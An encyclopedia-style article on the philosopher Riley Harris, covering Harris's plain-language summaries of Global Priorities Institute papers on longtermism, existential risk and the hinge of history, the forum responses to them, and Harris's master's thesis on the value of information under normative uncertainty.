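# Riley Harris's summaries of Global Priorities Institute research, and Harris's own work

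## Who is Riley Harris, and what are the summaries?

Riley Harris is a philosopher from Australia who works on decision-making under uncertainty and on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Harris also wrote at least nine plain-language summaries of research papers for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford, most of them in 2023 and 2024. Each summary takes a few minutes to read and explains the argument of a single paper to readers with no training in philosophy. Many of the papers concern how much weight people should give the distant future when making decisions now.

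Harris has a bachelor's degree in economics and a research master's in philosophy from the University of Adelaide. The master's thesis asks how to decide when unsure which moral theory or decision rule is correct. Harris described it in July 2022 in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, written for Effective Thesis, a programme that steers students towards useful research topics. By then Harris was also doing support work for GPI. Thomas (2023), a working paper by the GPI philosopher Teruji Thomas on whether we live in a simulation, acknowledges some of this work by thanking Harris "for assistance". Harris summarised the paper four months later.

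Harris was later affiliated with Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, lists the university as Harris's organisation in its web profile *Riley Harris*, which also prints abstracts of two papers in progress on AI risk. The author note in *Million Year View*, an entry in Reletter's directory of newsletters, describes Harris as a PhD student at Oxford and a former research assistant at GPI, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and from Macroscopic Ventures. The note is undated, and Harris's position at the end of 2026 is uncertain. A Riley Harris also co-wrote *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, a report for donors, with Moorhouse and three others. This is probably the same person, because Tyler John is another co-author and Harris had summarised one of John's papers.

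### GPI and its vocabulary

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to *Global Priorities Institute* on the EA Forum, the online discussion board of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and GPI studied the unsolved theoretical questions behind that aim. Its staff of philosophers, economists and psychologists ran 20 academic workshops and a series of working papers (research papers that circulate before, or alongside, publication in a journal or book). The series also included work by outside scholars.

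The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) first wrote for other academics. In its research agenda, the institute said that getting people to set priorities by effectiveness would first require a broad base of good research and more attention to these questions in universities. But donors, charities and governments were ultimately meant to act on the results, and few of them read philosophy journals. Jack Malde, a forum writer who produced short summaries of GPI papers on his own initiative, argued for plainer versions in *Mini summaries of GPI papers* (2022). He said that many people have neither the time nor the wish to read academic papers, even though the findings bear directly on what they should do.

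Much of this research rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Harris's summary of *In defence of fanaticism*, a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, opens with a choice between two charities. You have £1,500 to give away. One charity hands out mosquito nets, and your money will very likely save a life. The other wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can go on indefinitely, and the project will almost certainly fail. If we invent some numbers and give the project a one in a billion chance of creating 100 trillion extra lives, the expected value of the second gift is 100,000 lives, compared with about one for the nets.

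The sum comes out the same for a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, if survival would bring the same 100 trillion lives. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sums of this kind are a large part of the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further claim that effects on the far future matter most. The summarised papers reach different conclusions about whether to trust a sum that combines a tiny probability with an enormous payoff.

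### The shape of a summary

Every summary starts with a line naming the paper, its author and the summary's writer. It then introduces the paper's question, usually through something familiar. Harris's summary of *Longtermist institutional reform*, a paper by Tyler John and the philosopher William MacAskill, begins with politicians who think no further than the next election. Harris groups the causes of this short-sightedness into three, and gives each of four proposed reforms its own heading. The summary finishes with some looser ideas from the paper, a footnote and references, with no closing verdict from Harris.

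Harris often attributes opinions with phrases such as "MacAskill thinks" or "John and MacAskill believe", but often omits the attribution. In the same summary, Harris writes without naming anyone that a government should have to read and answer the advice of its future-research institutes. This proposal comes from the paper, so the sentence doesn't show whether Harris agrees with it.

Some of the caveats sit in the footnotes, and they can matter. Harris's summary of *Doomsday rings twice* explains an argument by the GPI philosopher Andreas Mogensen that our apparent importance in history is evidence of trouble ahead. Harris works through an example in which the probability of near-term extinction jumps from 5% to 98%. The example assumes that 100 billion people will ever have lived if humanity dies out soon. Only a footnote tells the reader that doubling this figure brings the 98% down to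 about 96%, and that the result is approximate anyway. (The footnote has "million" where it needs "billion". With billions the arithmetic works.)

The summaries appeared on GPI's website and then, in most cases, on the EA Forum, where posts such as Harris's *Paper summary* (2023) of the John and MacAskill paper were published jointly under GPI's account and Harris's own, "rileyharris". At least two also became episodes of a podcast that reads such texts aloud. The listings for both, one on Podbean and the other for Harris's *Summary of 'Are we living at the hinge of history?'*, include a warning that the audio leaves out footnotes and references. Listeners to the summary of the institutional reform paper miss only some citations, but a similar recording of the doomsday summary would omit its caveat about the numbers.

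### Which ones Harris wrote

GPI's final list of publications links to summaries of 18 papers. Harris is credited with nine of the summaries. The dates below are those of the forum posts.

| Paper | Author of the paper | Date of Harris's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist institutional reform | Tyler M. John and William MacAskill | 13 March 2023 |
| Are we living at the hinge of history? | William MacAskill | 13 March 2023 |
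| When should an effective altruist donate? | William MacAskill | 4 July 2023 |
| High risk, low reward | David Thorstad | 12 September 2023 |
| Simulation expectation | Teruji Thomas | 27 September 2023 |
| The scope of longtermism | David Thorstad | 18 December 2023 |
| In defence of fanaticism | Hayden Wilkinson | 9 May 2024 |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | David Thorstad | 22 May 2024 |
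| Doomsday rings twice | Andreas Mogensen | no date |

The choice of papers is fairly balanced. MacAskill, one of the best-known advocates of longtermism, wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Thorstad, one of its most persistent critics, wrote another three.

Harris had planned a slightly different set. In an undated forum comment, rileyharris suggested texts that would make good scripts, marked eight as summaries in progress and offered early copies to anyone who asked. Six of the eight came out, including "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils", which is on the list under its earlier title because Thorstad later renamed the paper "High risk, low reward". The other two, on "The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term" and on moral uncertainty about population ethics, never appeared on GPI's site. The summaries of "When should an effective altruist donate?", "The scope of longtermism"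 and "Against the singularity hypothesis" were not in the plan.

The other nine summaries in GPI's series need separate credit. Seven date from 2022, before Harris's first. GPI began the series in April of that year with a summary of "The case for strong longtermism", a paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, was writing summaries for the institute then. Rhys Southan's summary of Mogensen's "The weight of suffering" went up on the forum in May 2024, five days after Harris's last. GPI's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* also includes Adam Bales's "Will AI avoid exploitation?", but it is unclear who summarised it.

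Malde wrote much shorter digests outside the institute, with a "bottom line" for readers in a hurry. Posting as JKM, he wrote that GPI's own summaries were scattered, took the institute a lot of time to produce, and might be too long to attract many readers. He added a second batch of digests in May 2024.

Harris's work is easier to confuse with Noah Varley's *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, a sequence of nine forum posts. (One commenter calls the same writer Nicholas Kruus.) Varley set out to cover papers that GPI had not summarised and, as far as Varley knew, nobody else had either. That description was fair at the time, but GPI later published its own summaries of two of the papers. Varley's summary of "In defence of fanaticism" appeared in January 2024, nearly four months before Harris's, and Varley's post on "Against the singularity hypothesis" appeared in March,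 two months before Harris's. Each of these papers now has two summaries with almost identical titles, which readers can tell apart only by the byline.

### What readers made of them

The comments under Harris's summary of *When should an effective altruist donate?* are a good sample of the response. One reader called it "super accessible" and said they would never have read the paper itself. Another objected that MacAskill's paper dates from September 2019 and that much had changed by July 2023. ChatGPT had come out, which matters a great deal to a donor who worries about AI and is deciding whether to wait. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and many people had changed their minds about the value of spending money to grow the movement.

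The same reader had found an outdated number. According to the summary, each dollar given to Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income, eventually brings $100 to its top charities. That estimate came from 2015, and the page that the summary linked to now gave $30. The reader added that neither figure measures what one more dollar would do. Harris answered that a summary has to reflect the paper's content, added the paper's date to the post and promised to deal with the $30 figure soon. The forum post still has the $100 figure.

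Harris's answer is reasonable, because a summary that quietly updated MacAskill's argument would no longer be a summary of it. But the summaries are meant for people who won't read the paper, and those readers are the least likely to notice that the facts have changed. The same complaint came up in December 2023, when a reader asked why GPI was only then summarising "The scope of longtermism", a paper from 2021. In another thread, Harris thanked a commenter for spotting a mistake and reported a correction to the version on GPI's site.

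Forum votes are a crude measure of interest, but they suggest a modest audience. "Are we living at the hinge of history?" got 70 points, and Harris's summary of "High risk, low reward" (2023) got 69. Harris's summary of "Simulation expectation" got 10 points and no comments. "Against the singularity hypothesis" drew the most discussion, with 16 comments. Malde's first batch of digests got more points than any of these, at 98, which fits his suspicion that people wanted something shorter. But Thorstad's own forum post about the paper that became "High risk, low reward", a 20-minute read, got 182 points and 67 comments. It was posted a year before Harris's version, and readers could argue with the author directly.

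### Million Year View

In September 2023 Harris started a similar blog. In *Announcing Million Year View*, Harris (2023) promised to summarise research relevant to effective altruism and longtermism. The planned topics included existential risk, AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and decision theory. Harris also planned to write about cash transfers and forecasting, which GPI's summaries had not covered. Harris asked readers what they would like explained, and the only reply was an argument about nuclear war.

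Open Philanthropy's *Riley Harris — Global Priorities Research Blog* records a grant of $65,000 for a blog that summarises and communicates global priorities research. Despite this funding, the output was small. Reletter lists the newsletter as weekly but counts only 17 issues. Of the four most recent issues it lists, three are GPI summaries under friendlier titles. "The scope of longtermism", for instance, became "Is longtermism helpful?" The newest covers a subject from outside the GPI series, whether AI systems could introspect on their own possible consciousness.

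## How much priority should the long-term future get, in the papers Harris summarised?

Many longtermists think that reducing the risk of human extinction does far more good than any other use of the same money. David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at GPI, criticises this view in two of the papers Harris summarised. He argues in one that preventing extinction is worth surprisingly little if the danger is high, and in the other that long-run effects should determine only a few of our decisions. William MacAskill accepts longtermism but argues that longtermists should mostly save their money for later generations. Harris outlines all three arguments correctly but makes some slips and omissions that matter.

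### A short future is worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges people who believe both that humanity faces a high risk of existential catastrophe and that reducing this risk has astronomical value. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that a high risk makes reducing it less valuable, although it seems to do the opposite. His argument doesn't require his opponents to give up expected value or the idea that more happy lives make the world better.

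His model comes from Ord. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. The future is then worth v(1−r)/r. A risk of 20% per century makes it worth 4v, or four centuries like ours, and a risk of 2% makes it worth 49v.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The future becomes worth v(1−(1−f)r)/r, which is fv more than before, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk raises the total from 4v to 4.5v, and halving a 2% risk raises it from 49v to 49.5v. Both gains are half a century's worth of value, and even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth.

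Jonas Hallgren, a forum reader, asked why going from 20% to 10% isn't ten times as good as going from 2% to 1%. Harris answered that the risk goes back up to 20% next century and stays there, which lowers the value of the future we save. The numbers bear this out. Getting through this century is worth 5v in the dangerous world and 50v in the safer one, so ten times the probability buys a tenth of the value. (Another commenter, titotal, worked through the same totals but described the second case as a cut from 20% to 10%, when it should be 2% to 1%.)

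Thorstad then changes the model in his opponents' favour. If we could halve a 20% risk in every century, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v. If the value of a century grew with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 4.5v at a risk of 20%, but 49,950v at a risk of 0.2%. So assuming that value grows mainly helps the case of people who think we are already fairly safe.

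In the model, cutting the risk to zero in every future century has infinite value, because the sum over centuries never ends. Before writing the summary, Harris discussed this result in a forum comment on an earlier version of the paper, posted under the name rileyharris. The comment called it "the repugnant solution" and pointed out that it holds even if the original risk was tiny and each century is only just worth having. Harris then worried that a tiny chance of achieving it would be infinitely valuable too, "and everything breaks". Thorstad says in a footnote that he knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk in every future century. Harris's summary includes the result but leaves out the worry about tiny chances, which belongs to the debate over fanaticism.

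### The time of perils

Astronomical value comes back if the risk is high now but soon drops to a very low level and stays there. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let N be the number of perilous centuries and V_safe the value of a future at the later, lower risk. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

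The first part is always less than v. Nearly everything depends on the second, which shrinks quickly as N grows. Here is what Thorstad gets for removing a tenth of a 20% risk:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's draft pairs the figure of 160 centuries with a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula requires 0.01%.) He compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. For one, the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life follows, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. For the other, it lasts a year, so they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

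Harris describes the hypothesis as a perilous period of less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1%, with each century more valuable than the last. Thorstad's hypothesis doesn't include that growth in value. Harris's two numbers are also too generous, because they mark the point where Thorstad thinks the case becomes hopeless. Twenty perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% would meet both limits, and the cut would be worth only 0.4v. Harris adds that the hypothesis combines the earlier, weaker assumptions. Larks, another forum reader, correctly objected that it looked like a different model rather than a stronger one.

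Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser and so reduce the risk. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to supply some. If all nations united, a government that had acted for 5% of the world's population would act for twenty times as many people, so it might care up to twenty times as much about extinction. For the hypothesis to hold, the change would have to be far bigger. Governments could also become more patient, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

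Thorstad cites John and MacAskill's "Longtermist institutional reform" here. Harris explains its four main proposals: research institutes inside government, a permanent assembly of randomly chosen citizens, "posterity impact statements" that estimate how a law would affect future generations, and an upper house that represents those generations and could block legislation. Members of the upper house would get a pension decades later based on how well they had served the future. A reader posting as Science Dogood liked the idea of rewarding people in hindsight but feared that interest groups would capture the new institutions. The reader gave the example of NEPA, the American law that requires environmental reviews, and argued that it now harms the environment by delaying clean infrastructure. John and MacAskill would protect the citizens' assembly with short terms of perhaps two years, but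 short terms wouldn't protect the impact statements.

An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more technical reason for optimism. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while most people who worry about extinction are concerned about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country would rather leave others to pay.

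Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of the one in six he estimates for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Harris reports these arguments well but states Thorstad's conclusions more strongly than Thorstad does. Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument "among the best" for the hypothesis, while Harris calls it the best. Thorstad finds the three arguments "inconclusive", but Harris has him concluding that we probably don't live in the time of perils. That conclusion is still fair to Thorstad's wider views, because he called the hypothesis "unlikely to be true" on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

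### The missing argument about AI

Harris's most serious omission is a footnote in which Thorstad declines to discuss whether advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage every risk. Larks complained on the forum that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so Thorstad had attacked a strawman by leaving it out. titotal replied that Thorstad had covered the most popular arguments in the academic literature, and that a paper should be about one thing. Larks answered that Thorstad could then have stopped after showing how much depends on the time of perils, but instead spent many pages attacking the hypothesis and wrote his conclusion as if he had refuted it. titotal came to agree that AI deserved more than a footnote.

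Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that a risk of 10% per century could last. A civilisation that had discovered every technology could defend against every known danger and would face no more surprises. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, which Wei Dai thought perhaps 20% likely. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works on AI, thought that AI could be a lasting danger, because systems much cleverer than people might escape control in any century.

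Later debate has focused on how likely the time of perils needs to be. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell points out that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so it isn't enough for Thorstad to call the arguments inconclusive. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that we face two perilous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century. By the formula, removing a tenth of today's risk is still worth about 160v, compared with 0.1v in the simple model.

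Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replied that nobody has justified the 1% probability. The risk would have to be startlingly high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. He added that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and that most such futures must have tiny probabilities. Yetter-Chappell answered that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that Thorstad's published paper had not tried to show that the probability was negligible.

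Yetter-Chappell has the stronger argument in this exchange. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Thorstad's conditions are also less demanding than they look, because they could easily be met together. An AI system that reliably prevented catastrophes would reduce the risk quickly, greatly and permanently. How likely that is remains an open question, which Thorstad set aside in his footnote.

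### How many decisions does longtermism cover?

Even if reducing extinction risk is sometimes the best thing to do, the far future might have little bearing on most decisions. Thorstad gives three reasons to think so in *The scope of longtermism*.

He calls the first rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Even huge events can have little lasting effect. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. (Harris writes of bombed "cities" in both countries, while Thorstad writes of "areas".) Some effects do seem to last, such as the slave trade's damage to social trust in parts of Africa. But these cases are rare and disputed, and the events usually had enormous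 short-term effects too.

Washing out means that good and bad possibilities cancel. If you drive down the road, you might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. We have few tested forecasts looking even 20 or 30 years ahead, and it is still hard to say whether Rome's sack of Carthage was good for the world.

The last reason is option unawareness, which means not knowing about some of the available options. For example, saving the sight of seventeen particular children on the right days might set history on a better course. But nobody knows about this option, so a donor choosing between half a dozen childhood blindness charities can't pick it.

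Thorstad allows an exception, which Harris puts in a footnote. In the 1990s the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Astronomers can predict impacts well, and preventing extinction has a lasting effect. On a low estimate of 10 trillion future lives, Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per life. But his own inputs, one impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an impact would wipe us out, give a cost of about $42,000 per life. That is more than the several thousand dollars a good global health charity needs to save a life. The survey is clearly better than such a charity only if the future holds something like a quadrillion lives, which is still near the bottom of the range he cites.

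In the journal version, Thorstad attacks only the claim that long-term effects far outweigh short-term ones. He leaves open whether the best action for the present is often close to the best for the future too. Harris worked from the earlier working paper and doesn't draw this distinction, so the summary reads as a broader attack on longtermism.

In a comment on the summary, Artūrs Kaņepājs objected that longtermists already know all this, which is why they concentrate on extinction. Extinction is permanent, so its effects can't fade and nobody needs to forecast the details. The forum user tobytrem replied that GPI wanted to find out whether longtermism has implications beyond extinction. In the journal version, Thorstad adds that attempts to prevent extinction can backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry safer, and they may have helped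 to fund a company that will build dangerous systems. So the permanence of extinction answers the worry about fading effects, but the good and bad effects of trying to prevent it can still cancel out.

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists had ever answered Thorstad. In May 2025, the economist Philip Trammell replied that they had answered his criticisms before he made them. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as the top global health charity does in the short term. On this argument, longtermism holds in every decision about where to give a dollar, because asteroid monitoring is always an option. Trammell also doubted the evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had regained their pre-war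 populations by the mid-1950s. If the bombs set growth back by ten years, the cities could have recovered and still be permanently ten years behind where they would otherwise have been.

Trammell's argument is valid, and Thorstad concedes that a single option of this kind may be enough to make longtermism true of a decision. But other commenters pointed out that most longtermists don't give to asteroid monitoring, and that it may already be fully funded. Trammell replied that he wasn't defending work on AI risk or longtermism as a whole. His argument therefore gives little support to the causes that longtermists prefer to fund.

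### Spend now or save?

A longtermist still has to decide when to spend money. A dollar that earns 5% a year above inflation becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, so waiting looks attractive unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that the present probably doesn't. He asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live, and measures a period's influence by the expected good that a given amount of money would do if spent directly in that period.

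He starts with base rates. If humanity settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there would be about a trillion trillion people to come. Before we look at any evidence, our chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million. To raise that chance to one in ten, we would need evidence that favours the claim by a factor of ten million, compared with a factor of about three from a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance.

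Harris mistakenly supposes here that only 100 million people are still to come. MacAskill assumes a hundred trillion, and the figure of 100 million comes from the odds. Harris also repeats MacAskill's claim that we would need evidence about three million times as strong as the trial. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because the strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so fifteen such trials would be enough. MacAskill's better point is that we have no trials on this question, only informal arguments.

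He also argues that an educated European in 1600 would have done better to leave money to us, because that person believed in werewolves, thought slavery was natural and knew almost nothing about the risks to humanity's survival. Our own knowledge also has large gaps, so our descendants can probably use our money better than we can.

MacAskill grants that the present is unusual, because we all live on one planet, where a single group can still influence everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Harris writes that these facts are evidence that our time "may be the most influential". This is consistent with the paper's conclusion, because evidence can make a claim much likelier and still leave it very unlikely. For example, evidence that makes a claim a thousand times likelier could raise its probability from one in 100 million to only one in 100,000. One reader thought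 Harris had contradicted the paper, and a worked example like this would have prevented the confusion.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejected both of MacAskill's arguments. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, but people who call this the hinge of history usually mean that our survival is in doubt. That doubt makes the starting probability much less tiny. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, our chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

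Mogensen objects to the argument from the past because donors are choosing between spending and investing today, and MacAskill shows only that spending does more good than it used to. If investing has improved just as fast, the trend is no reason to invest. Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

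The base-rate objection is more damaging, and it is in some tension with Thorstad's result. A high risk of extinction makes it more likely that we live at a decisive time, but it also makes the future less valuable unless the risk later falls.

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the development of such AI as a key moment when some distribution of power or values could become permanent, quite possibly within our lifetimes. MacAskill's 2020 paper treated the arguments for this kind of lock-in as too weak to overcome the base rate. If those arguments are right, a 200-year investment would pay out long after the most important decisions had been made.

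## What has Harris written about uncertainty?

Harris's main work on uncertainty is a master's thesis completed in October 2021. It is about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about moral theories and decision rules rather than facts. For example, a donor could know exactly what two charities will achieve and still be unsure whether future people matter as much as present ones. Harris marked all three essays in the thesis as unpublished and not submitted to a journal.

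Three of Harris's later summaries for GPI also concern uncertainty. They cover tiny chances of enormous benefits and what we can infer from our own existence. (GPI's summaries of "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values" and "The paralysis argument" cover similar ground, but they aren't among the nine credited to Harris.)

### Is it worth finding out how to decide?

Harris asks when it would be worth learning more about how we should make decisions. The value of a piece of information is the most that a rational person would give up to get it. In one of Harris's examples, Artemis is considering a drug that helps some people and makes others ill, depending on their genes. A genetic test could change Artemis's decision by providing facts about the world, and a course in decision theory could change it just as much by helping Artemis judge how much risk to accept.

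An invented example shows how to put a price on such a course. You can either take £10 for sure or toss a coin for £30 or nothing. You think it equally likely that you should maximise expected value and that you should choose the option with the best worst case (maximin).

| Option | Score under expected value | Score under maximin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 for sure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

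If you go by the average, you take the £10. Suppose somebody could tell you which rule is right. There is a 50% chance you would learn it was expected value and choose the coin toss, which scores 15. Otherwise you would still take the £10. Your average would rise from 10 to 12.5, so the answer is worth £2.50 to you.

This calculation makes sense only if the two rules' scores are on the same scale, and Harris argues that they are. Any sensible rule gives a sure £10 the same score. Each rule also implies that a given gamble is exactly as good as some sure amount, so sure amounts provide a common scale. The argument is convincing as long as you already know how valuable each outcome is, which Harris assumes throughout the first essay. In a forum post, *Key points of my thesis*, Harris calls the comparison "quite easy" and invites the many people who disagree to explain why.

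Free information isn't always worth having. Earlier theorems showed that people who maximise expected value never lose on average by learning free facts, and that no other rule guarantees this. But learning about decision rules can be less useful. You might discover that the correct rule lowers the score of every option but leaves their order unchanged. You would then do what you had already planned, but think less of it. Harris therefore disputes a claim by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord that moral information becomes extremely valuable when the stakes are high, because if the information has negative value, higher stakes make it worse.

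Harris's main theorem is that free information is safe to accept if, whatever you might learn, your best option afterwards would look at least as good as your best option looks now. The coin toss example meets this condition, because your best option scores 10 now and would score 15 or 10 afterwards.

Harris calls this condition necessary as well as sufficient, which is too strong. If the sure payment were £6, your best option would be the coin toss, worth £7.50 on average, and learning that maximin was right would leave you with only £6. That breaks the condition, but learning the answer would still be worth £3, because it would raise your average from £7.50 to £10.50. A medical test can also be worth taking even if it brings bad news. Harris's proof relies on a person who judges everything by its worst case, so it doesn't show that the condition is necessary for anyone else.

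People who judge every option by its worst case also value information strangely. In the original example, such a person is guaranteed at least £10 with or without the answer, so they wouldn't pay a penny for it. Harris finds it absurd to refuse to pay one cent for perfect information, and concludes that rational decision rules must meet stricter conditions than the theorem assumes.

Harris claimed to be the first to model the value of this kind of information, but the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell had written about a closely related question three months earlier, in *The Value of Normative Information* (2021). Russell found that two attractive principles are inconsistent: that learning normative truths is useful, and that learning facts is useful. Harris's thesis avoids the conflict because it doesn't guarantee that either kind of information is worth having.

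In a July 2022 note, Harris was "pretty pessimistic" about these results. Harris wrote that somebody could probably find a better way to set up the problem, and that even if the approach was sound, it would need more work to be useful for real decisions.

### Trammell's endless levels

Averaging two rules is itself a rule, and you might doubt it too. Harris's model comes from Philip Trammell, who arranges such doubts in levels. A rule at the first level turns the possible outcomes of an option into a score. A rule at the second level turns the first-level scores into a new score, and so on without end. Trammell proved that under certain conditions only one number is consistent with the scores at every level. You could then treat that number as the option's value, even though you aren't certain of any rule.

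One of the conditions is the analogue principle, which holds that whichever rule is correct at one level is correct at all of them. Harris thinks this gives extreme rules too much influence. If you are 99% confident in expected value and 1% confident in maximin, the coin toss scores 15 under expected value and 0 under maximin at the first level. At the second level, expected value gives the average of those scores weighted by your confidence, which is 14.85, and maximin still gives 0. At the third, expected value gives about 14.70. The score keeps falling towards zero at higher levels, so maximin determines the result even though you are only 1% confident in it.

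Harris compares this to a parliament in which the same members meet infinitely many times. One extremist has no opponent and shifts the result slightly at every session. The extremist eventually gets everything, although nobody has learnt anything new since the first meeting. Harris concludes that the principle counts the same opinion repeatedly, and that higher-level rules can't be quite like ordinary ones.

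But the most extreme rule determines the result by itself only if it is as extreme as maximin, and Trammell excludes such rules. As Harris explains in the third essay, Trammell also requires every rule to give a score strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below. If we replace maximin with a rule that gives 90% of the weight to the worst score and 10% to the average, the value of the coin toss settles at about £13.76 instead of zero. The cautious rule then has about 9% of the influence despite having only 1% of the confidence, so Harris is right about the repeated counting, but it has far less effect than the thesis suggests. In the forum post, Harris allows that the principle might be "defensible after all".

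### Comparing moral theories

Moral theories are harder to compare than decision rules because they differ on what is valuable. Harris's second essay discusses a case from MacAskill and Ord. Jill, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, while splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Jill thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

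Harris thinks Jill should split the vial, because giving either patient everything risks a grave wrong. Splitting is never the best option, since it achieves 49 instead of 50 if chimpanzees don't count and 98 instead of 100 if they do. But it has the highest average, at 73.5 compared with 50 for each of the alternatives. If Jill simply acted on whichever view she found more likely, she would never split the vial.

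These averages assume that a unit of human welfare matters equally on both views. That is plausible here, but a utilitarian's reasons to steal and another person's absolute duty not to steal have no obvious common unit. Harris therefore defends weak comparability, the claim that we can sometimes, but not always, tell which of two theories gives us the stronger reason.

MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a general method that would always give an answer. It stretches or shrinks each theory's scores until every theory's scores have the same variance, so that each theory has equal influence. Harris objects that this ignores how people come to hold their views. Suppose you used to think that humans matter far more than other animals, and now think they matter equally. You may have decided that animals matter more than you thought, or that humans matter less. Your reason to avoid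 eating meat should be stronger in the first case. But the pattern of scores is the same in both cases, so the method gives the same answer.

Harris also offers a new argument for weak comparability, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that each of us is a series of selves connected by psychological continuity, with no deeper fact that makes them one person. Harris can tell that feeling at peace now is better than being depressed years ago. If those two selves are in effect different people, we can sometimes compare the welfare of different people. And if we can treat a moral theory as a person with preferences, we can sometimes compare theories too.

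The last step is the weakest. Harris's past and present selves both had feelings, and the present one remembers the depression, but moral theories have no feelings or memories to compare. In the 2022 note, Harris doubted whether this argument would work once spelt out in full. Weak comparability doesn't depend on the argument, though, because cases like Jill's show that some comparisons make sense.

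### Unsure how to decide how to decide

In the third essay, Harris returns to the endless levels of doubt, which philosophers call the regress problem. He imagines Ada, an official who must choose between two environmental policies but doesn't know how much weight to give future generations. On one view, policy B scores 100 and policy A scores 30. On the other two, B scores 10 to A's 20 and 1 to A's 10. If Ada finds the three views equally likely, B has the higher average, 37 against 20, but A scores higher on two of the three views. So she needs a rule for choosing between averaging the scores and going with the majority of views, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on.

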